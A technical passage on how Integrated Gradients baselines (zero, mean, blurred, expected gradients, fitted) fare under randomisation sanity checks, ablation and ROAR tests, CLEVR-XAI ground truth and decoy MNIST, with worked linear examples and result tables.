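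They didn't test IG, but their half-digit task would suit a comparison of baselines. When the lower half of a digit is missing, the evidence for "incomplete" consists of black pixels. With a black baseline, IG assigns those pixels zero attribution in both the trained and the random network. With the mean picture as the baseline, the pixels where strokes are missing can receive attribution, which can differ between the two networks.

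*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) argues that a method can do badly in the cascade for reasons other than ignoring the parameters. One reason is that the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last stages. A feature detector that fires strongly for a bird still does so when the layers above it are random, so the bird may continue to influence the output. If it does, the explanation halfway through the cascade should still partly resemble the original. Conversely, a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would pass perfectly.

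Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, accept the test and change the explanations instead. They compute a map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. A pixel in the chosen class's map keeps a positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to zero. In a random network with 1,000 classes, only about one pixel in 500 would keep its score, so the map is almost blank. (Gupta and Arora's estimate of one in 1,000 leaves out the negative scores.) A trained network's map keeps more of its pixels because the network scores the chosen class much higher than the others.

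They applied this competition between classes to gradient times input and to layer-wise relevance propagation, and both then passed. It would not solve IG's baseline problem. IG multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is the same for every class, so the competition depends only on the gradients. A pixel at the baseline value still scores zero for every class, and the scores of the pixels that survive the competition still include the difference as a factor.

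### Refitting the baseline or holding it fixed

The mean picture and EG's training examples don't depend on the network, so the test needs no changes for them. When a baseline is fitted to the model's output, one can keep the old baseline after randomising the weights or search for a new one, and the two choices can give very different results.

The microphone model has weights $(1,-1)$, the readings are $(7,5)$, and the baseline is the nearest neutral input. Randomising the weights might give $(0.6,0.8)$.

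| Network | Baseline | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (6, 6) | (1, 1) |
| Random, baseline held fixed | (6, 6) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Random, baseline refitted | (2.1, −1.6) | (3.0, 5.2) |

With the baseline held fixed, both networks have the difference factor $(1,-1)$, and the formula for the shared pattern applies. This version tests only the gradients, but the baseline still contains information about the trained network, which can make the random network's map look more like the original.

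Refitting the baseline to the randomised network tests the whole procedure that a user would follow. In a linear model, the attributions from the nearest neutral input are proportional to the squared weights, so after refitting, the attributions for the two networks no longer share a factor. With many features and unrelated weights, the correlation between the two sets of attributions would be about zero, whether or not their signs are kept. This baseline would pass the test easily, even though it divides the credit wrongly among the features.

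Refitting can also fail. Adebayo and colleagues drew their random weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a small classifier with such weights can give nearly equal probabilities to every class for every image. A search for the input with maximum entropy then has almost nothing to improve and may return its starting point, so a search that starts from black may produce a black baseline again. Canonical Integrated Gradients would still select the few per cent of training images with the most neutral predictions, but tiny random differences would decide which ones. A search for a decision threshold may find no solution.

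The covariance baseline also needs both versions. For the microphones, the trained network's pattern is $(1,0)$. Keeping that pattern but using the random weights gives the reference point $(-1.2,5)$, where the random network outputs 3.28 instead of the zero that the method is supposed to guarantee.

The label test suits fitted baselines better. A network trained on shuffled labels makes confident predictions for the images it has memorised, so a search for a neutral or counterfactual input has a clear prediction to change. The test is still worth running both with the original baseline and with a refitted one. If the attributions change only after refitting, the baseline search is sensitive to the weights, but the gradients may not be.

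## Ablation tests and tests with a known answer

An explanation can respond correctly to shifted inputs and randomised weights and still rank the wrong features first. Ablation tests check the ranking by removing the top-ranked features and measuring how fast the model's score falls. Other tests use a task whose designer knows which features matter. Both kinds directly measure how IG performs with different baselines, although which baseline scores best in an ablation test can depend on how the test removes features.

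### Removing the top-ranked pixels

A typical ablation test on images has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for an image and rank its pixels.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill, such as the mean colour.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its score for the correct class.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, and average the curves over many images.

Sturmfels and colleagues ran this test in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 images that it classified correctly. They compared baselines including a blurred copy of the input, uniform noise, Gaussian noise around the input, and training images (that is, EG). Every method used 500 samples, and a random ranking served as a control. They used two fills, the mean and a blurred copy of the image.

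Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the fill was also blurred. Using equal numbers of samples probably hurt EG's results, if anything, because EG needs more samples than IG with a single baseline to reach the same precision.

When pixels are removed one at a time, the neighbours of a missing pixel reveal roughly what it looked like. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore also tried replacing a whole box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. The researchers suggest that this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. A map of random values also has its centre of mass near the middle, so the box covers much the same region whatever the baseline, and the test can hardly distinguish between baselines.

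### The fill is a second baseline

Removing a pixel means choosing what to put in its place. IG's baseline involves the same choice, and the two interact. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing the features in a set $S$ with fill values $c_i$ lowers the score by

$$F(x)-F(x_{S\to c})=\sum_{i\in S} w_i(x_i-c_i).$$

Each term in the sum is the IG attribution of feature $i$ from the baseline $c$. Ranking the features by their attributions, with the fill as the baseline, therefore gives the largest possible drop at every step.

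Take $F(x)=x_1+x_2$ with the input $(0.9, 0.5)$, and suppose the training means are 0.8 and 0.1.

| Fill | Drop from removing $x_1$ | Drop from removing $x_2$ | Baseline that ranks the larger drop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 | 0.5 | Zero |
| Training mean | 0.1 | 0.4 | Training mean |

Each baseline wins the test that uses it as the fill. Neither result is evidence that zero or the mean represents missing information better.

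An ablation test can also miss IG's failure to credit pixels that match a constant baseline if it fills removed pixels with the baseline color. The two-pixel model $x_1(1-x_2)$ outputs 1 for a white pixel next to a black one, and IG with a black baseline gives the black pixel zero attribution. Replacing that pixel with white lowers the score to 0, so the pixel does affect the output. But a test that fills with black leaves the image and the score unchanged, which appears to confirm the zero attribution.

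Deep networks aren't linear, so a baseline that matches the fill isn't guaranteed to score best, but the bias is likely to remain. In Sturmfels and colleagues' test, the blurred baseline and the blurred fill used the same amount of blur, so an image with all its pixels removed was identical to the baseline. The blurred baseline's good result on that test is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Izzo and colleagues gave their neutral baseline a similar advantage by replacing features with their neutral values.

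The mean fill may have helped the two best-scoring methods as well. In a linear model, EG gives the same attributions as a mean-image baseline, and averaging over uniform noise gives the same attributions as a mid-grey baseline. ImageNet's mean colour is fairly close to mid-grey, so both of these equivalent baselines are close to the fill. The two methods' good results with the blurred fill are more convincing, because neither baseline resembles a blurred copy of the input.

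A fairer design would test every baseline with every fill and give most weight to the pairs in which the two differ. Sturmfels and colleagues recommend such a comparison but leave it to future work. They wonder whether the uniform noise baseline would do better with a noise fill, and whether the training image baseline would do better if another image gradually replaced the original.

### The same test with only the baseline changed

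*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares zero, mean and blurred baselines on the same network and the same 500 ImageNet photographs. Its metric, DiffID, is the insertion score (confidence as the top-ranked pixels are restored) minus the deletion score (confidence as they are removed). In the paper's main comparison, for example, IG with a zero baseline scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion for ResNet18, for a DiffID of 0.159.

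Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score is meant to cancel distortions that come from altering the image. If patchy images lower the network's confidence regardless of which pixels are missing, both scores fall. But the subtraction doesn't cancel the advantage of a baseline that matches the fill. In a linear model, such a baseline gives both the highest insertion score and the lowest deletion score, so the subtraction adds the two advantages.

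The comparison also covers two methods that replace IG's straight path. Guided IG first changes the features with the smallest gradients, and Spectral IG adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

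IG's gain from replacing the zero baseline with blur is 0.147, which is much too large to be noise. The same method with the same baseline scored 0.156 here and 0.159 in the main comparison, a difference of 0.003.

Each method has a different best baseline, though. Blur comes first only for IG, and it comes last for Spectral IG. It would probably come first in every row if it were simply the best stand-in for missing information, or if it won only because it matched the fill. The quality of a baseline evidently depends on the path, so the ranking for IG doesn't carry over to its variants. The comparison also leaves out EG and all the fitted baselines, and it gives only one DiffID score per baseline rather than one per combination of baseline and fill.

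### Retraining after the removal

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted ablation tests because altering a picture may lower a network's score merely by making the picture unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the original fall was due to unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

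Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds this retraining into the test:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. IG, with a black baseline and 25 integration steps, did no better than a random ranking, and neither did plain gradients or guided backpropagation.

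*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that IG also performed poorly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, even though it satisfies its axioms. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested IG on the same dataset, the retrained network lost no accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

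IG can do much better on ROAR with the same black baseline. Hooker and colleagues also computed IG maps for 15 noisy copies of each image, squared the values and averaged them. The averaged maps far outperformed both the original maps and the random ranking. Changing the path can help too. On CIFAR-10, removing half of the pixels as ranked by Spectral IG with a zero baseline cut the retrained network's accuracy to about 30 per cent. This was the lowest of all the methods compared, including ordinary IG with the same baseline.

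These image experiments therefore don't show how the mean image or EG would do on ROAR. Retraining tests on tabular data gave mixed results. Averaged baselines beat a zero baseline on Bardhan and colleagues' particle-collision data, but when Izzo and colleagues tested Shapley values, the best baseline depended on the dataset.

Retraining reduces the problem with the fill but doesn't eliminate it. The new network can learn that the mean colour often means "missing", so a mean-coloured patch no longer disrupts its predictions. But removing a pixel that already had the mean colour leaves the image unchanged, so a method that ranks such pixels first wastes removals on them. IG with a mean-colour baseline gives these pixels zero attribution, whereas IG with a black baseline may rank them highly. ROAR would therefore still favour the mean baseline somewhat over the black one, and a second run with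 a different fill would show by how much.

### What a retrained network can do without

ROAR measures how well a retrained network performs without the removed features, not whether the original network used them. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a dataset with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An attribution method that gives all the credit to the first feature describes the model correctly. But after ROAR removes that feature, the retrained model can use the second and lose almost no accuracy, so the correct attributions get a poor score. If an incorrect method split the credit between the two features, ROAR would remove both sooner and give that method a better score.

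Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and remove features at several levels, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. This test can reveal redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used. Photographs contain many such copies, as the 63.5 per cent accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels suggests.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry the signal. All 16 also contain a shared distractor about ten times as strong as the signal. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the four signal features. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes a terrible ranking look good.

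But the 12 features are suppressor variables, like the second microphone. Removing them makes the original model fail, while a retrained model can learn to cancel the distractor using the other four. The test without retraining therefore correctly measures the original model's reliance on the suppressors, while ROAR correctly shows which features carry the signal. On data like these, ROAR should rank the covariance baseline, which gives suppressors no credit, above the zero, mean and EG baselines.

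### A preference for smooth maps

A ROAR score also depends on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* without using any explanations. They removed either randomly scattered pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, then retrained the model.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
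|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Although neither choice contains any information about the network, the rectangle would count as a far better "explanation", because a network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but not the contents of a large hole.

Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps from several methods, including IG, with a Gaussian filter before running ROAR. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The filter uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network. ROAD, a variant designed to reduce some of ROAR's distortions, had the same problem, with improvements in 78 of 81 comparisons.

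A new baseline could therefore raise IG's ROAR score merely by making its maps less speckled. The improvement from squaring and averaging noisy maps may partly have the same cause. Applying the same blur to the maps from every baseline before ranking the pixels could test this. If the new baseline's advantage disappears, smoothness probably explains it.

Ablation tests that do not retrain the network have a different problem with shape. If a map is so precise that the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, the hole still shows a bird's shape, and the network may remain confident because the map was accurate.

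### Questions about a single object

Tests with a known answer don't need a fill, because they leave the input unchanged. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* pairs computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" The answer depends on one object, so the attributions should fall on it. They should move when the question is about a different object in the same scene.

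The paper scores each map in two ways. If $R_k$ is the non-negative attribution of pixel $k$ and $G$ is the set of pixels on the target object,

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{k\in G}R_k}{\sum_k R_k},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|\text{top }|G|\text{ pixels}\,\cap\,G|}{|G|}.$$

Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target. Rank accuracy is the share of the top *K* pixels by attribution that lie on the target, where *K* is the number of pixels the target covers. If the target covers 400 pixels and 212 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels lie on it, rank accuracy is 0.53.

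The network answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. IG's scores depended heavily on the baseline:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| IG, mean colour | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The mean image scored almost as well as the mean colour. IG with the zero baseline did worse than plain gradients on both scores. It still did well above chance, which is low because the average target covers only 2.6 per cent of the image.

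This is the clearest measured case in which a baseline estimated from data repairs IG, but the scenes suit that baseline unusually well. The mean colour nearly matches their grey background, so the background gets almost no attribution, whatever the gradients are. Suppose that with a zero baseline 27 per cent of the attribution falls on the target, 11 per cent on other objects and 62 per cent on the background. Removing the background's share would raise the target's to $27/38$, or 71 per cent, without changing how IG treats the objects. The real split may be different, but the loss of background attribution could account for the whole improvement by itself.

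The grey background in CLEVR is uninformative, so it should get zero attribution. In a photograph where a grey road helps the network recognise a car, zero attribution to the road would be wrong. Some CLEVR objects are also grey, and the mean-colour baseline may partly miss them. Scoring grey targets separately would show whether this baseline misses grey objects as a black baseline misses black ones.

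However, the difference factor alone couldn't put 71 per cent of the attribution on the right object, because it is the same for every question about a scene and the scenes have 6.5 objects on average. The gradients must contribute a large part of that. IG's mass accuracy rises to 0.97 when all objects are counted as correct, but this is much less impressive because a grey baseline automatically suppresses the background.

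The researchers also used benchmark scores to choose the baseline and one of ten ways to combine the colour channels, so 0.71 is probably slightly optimistic. But they had only three baselines to choose from, so this selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.44.

A network might use something outside the target, such as its shadow, to identify its shape, so the researchers separately scored questions about colour, which the network can only answer from the object itself. IG scored 0.70 on mass and 0.54 on rank for these questions, almost the same as for all questions.

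*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* says that IG's good result contradicts ROAR, and suggests that retraining may make ROAR too remote from the original model. For IG, part of the contradiction disappears when the baseline is the same. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline, and IG with black also did badly on CLEVR-XAI. They also used 25 integration steps, whereas the CLEVR-XAI experiments used 300 to 30,000, enough to bring the completeness error below 1 per cent. But the tests must also disagree for other reasons, because guided backpropagation, which has no baseline, did well on CLEVR-XAI and badly on ROAR too.

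### A planted shortcut

Using an object mask assumes that the network relies on the same parts of an image as a person would. Decoy MNIST tests a case where it relies on something else. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a patch in the top left corner of every handwritten digit image so that its brightness indicates the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The trained network was more than 99 per cent accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

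EG with training images as baselines highlighted the patch. An edge detector that doesn't use the network highlighted the digit, and many people would prefer its map. The demonstration suggests that EG can reveal an unexpected shortcut, but it doesn't compare EG with a constant baseline. IG with a constant baseline can also find planted features, as it did with a black baseline in Adebayo and colleagues' test with bird and dog backgrounds.

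The formulas predict where the baselines should differ on decoy MNIST. Suppose the network uses only the patch, gives the matching digit a probability of 1, and is undecided between two digits when the brightness is exactly halfway between theirs. By completeness, the patch then receives the whole difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. If all ten digits are equally common, its attributions are:

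| Baseline | Digit 0 | Digit 4 or 5 | Any other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean picture | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the black baseline, the shortcut patch gets no attribution for the digit 0, because that digit's patch is black. The mean image's patch has a shade halfway between those for 4 and 5, so the shortcut patch gets only half of the attribution for those two digits. EG gives the patch the same attribution for every digit.

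All three baselines give the patch an average attribution of 0.9 over the ten digits. Any baseline would, because the network's ten probabilities at the baseline add up to 1 and so average 0.1. A benchmark that reported only this average would rate the three baselines as equal, even though one of them gives a completely wrong explanation for every 0.
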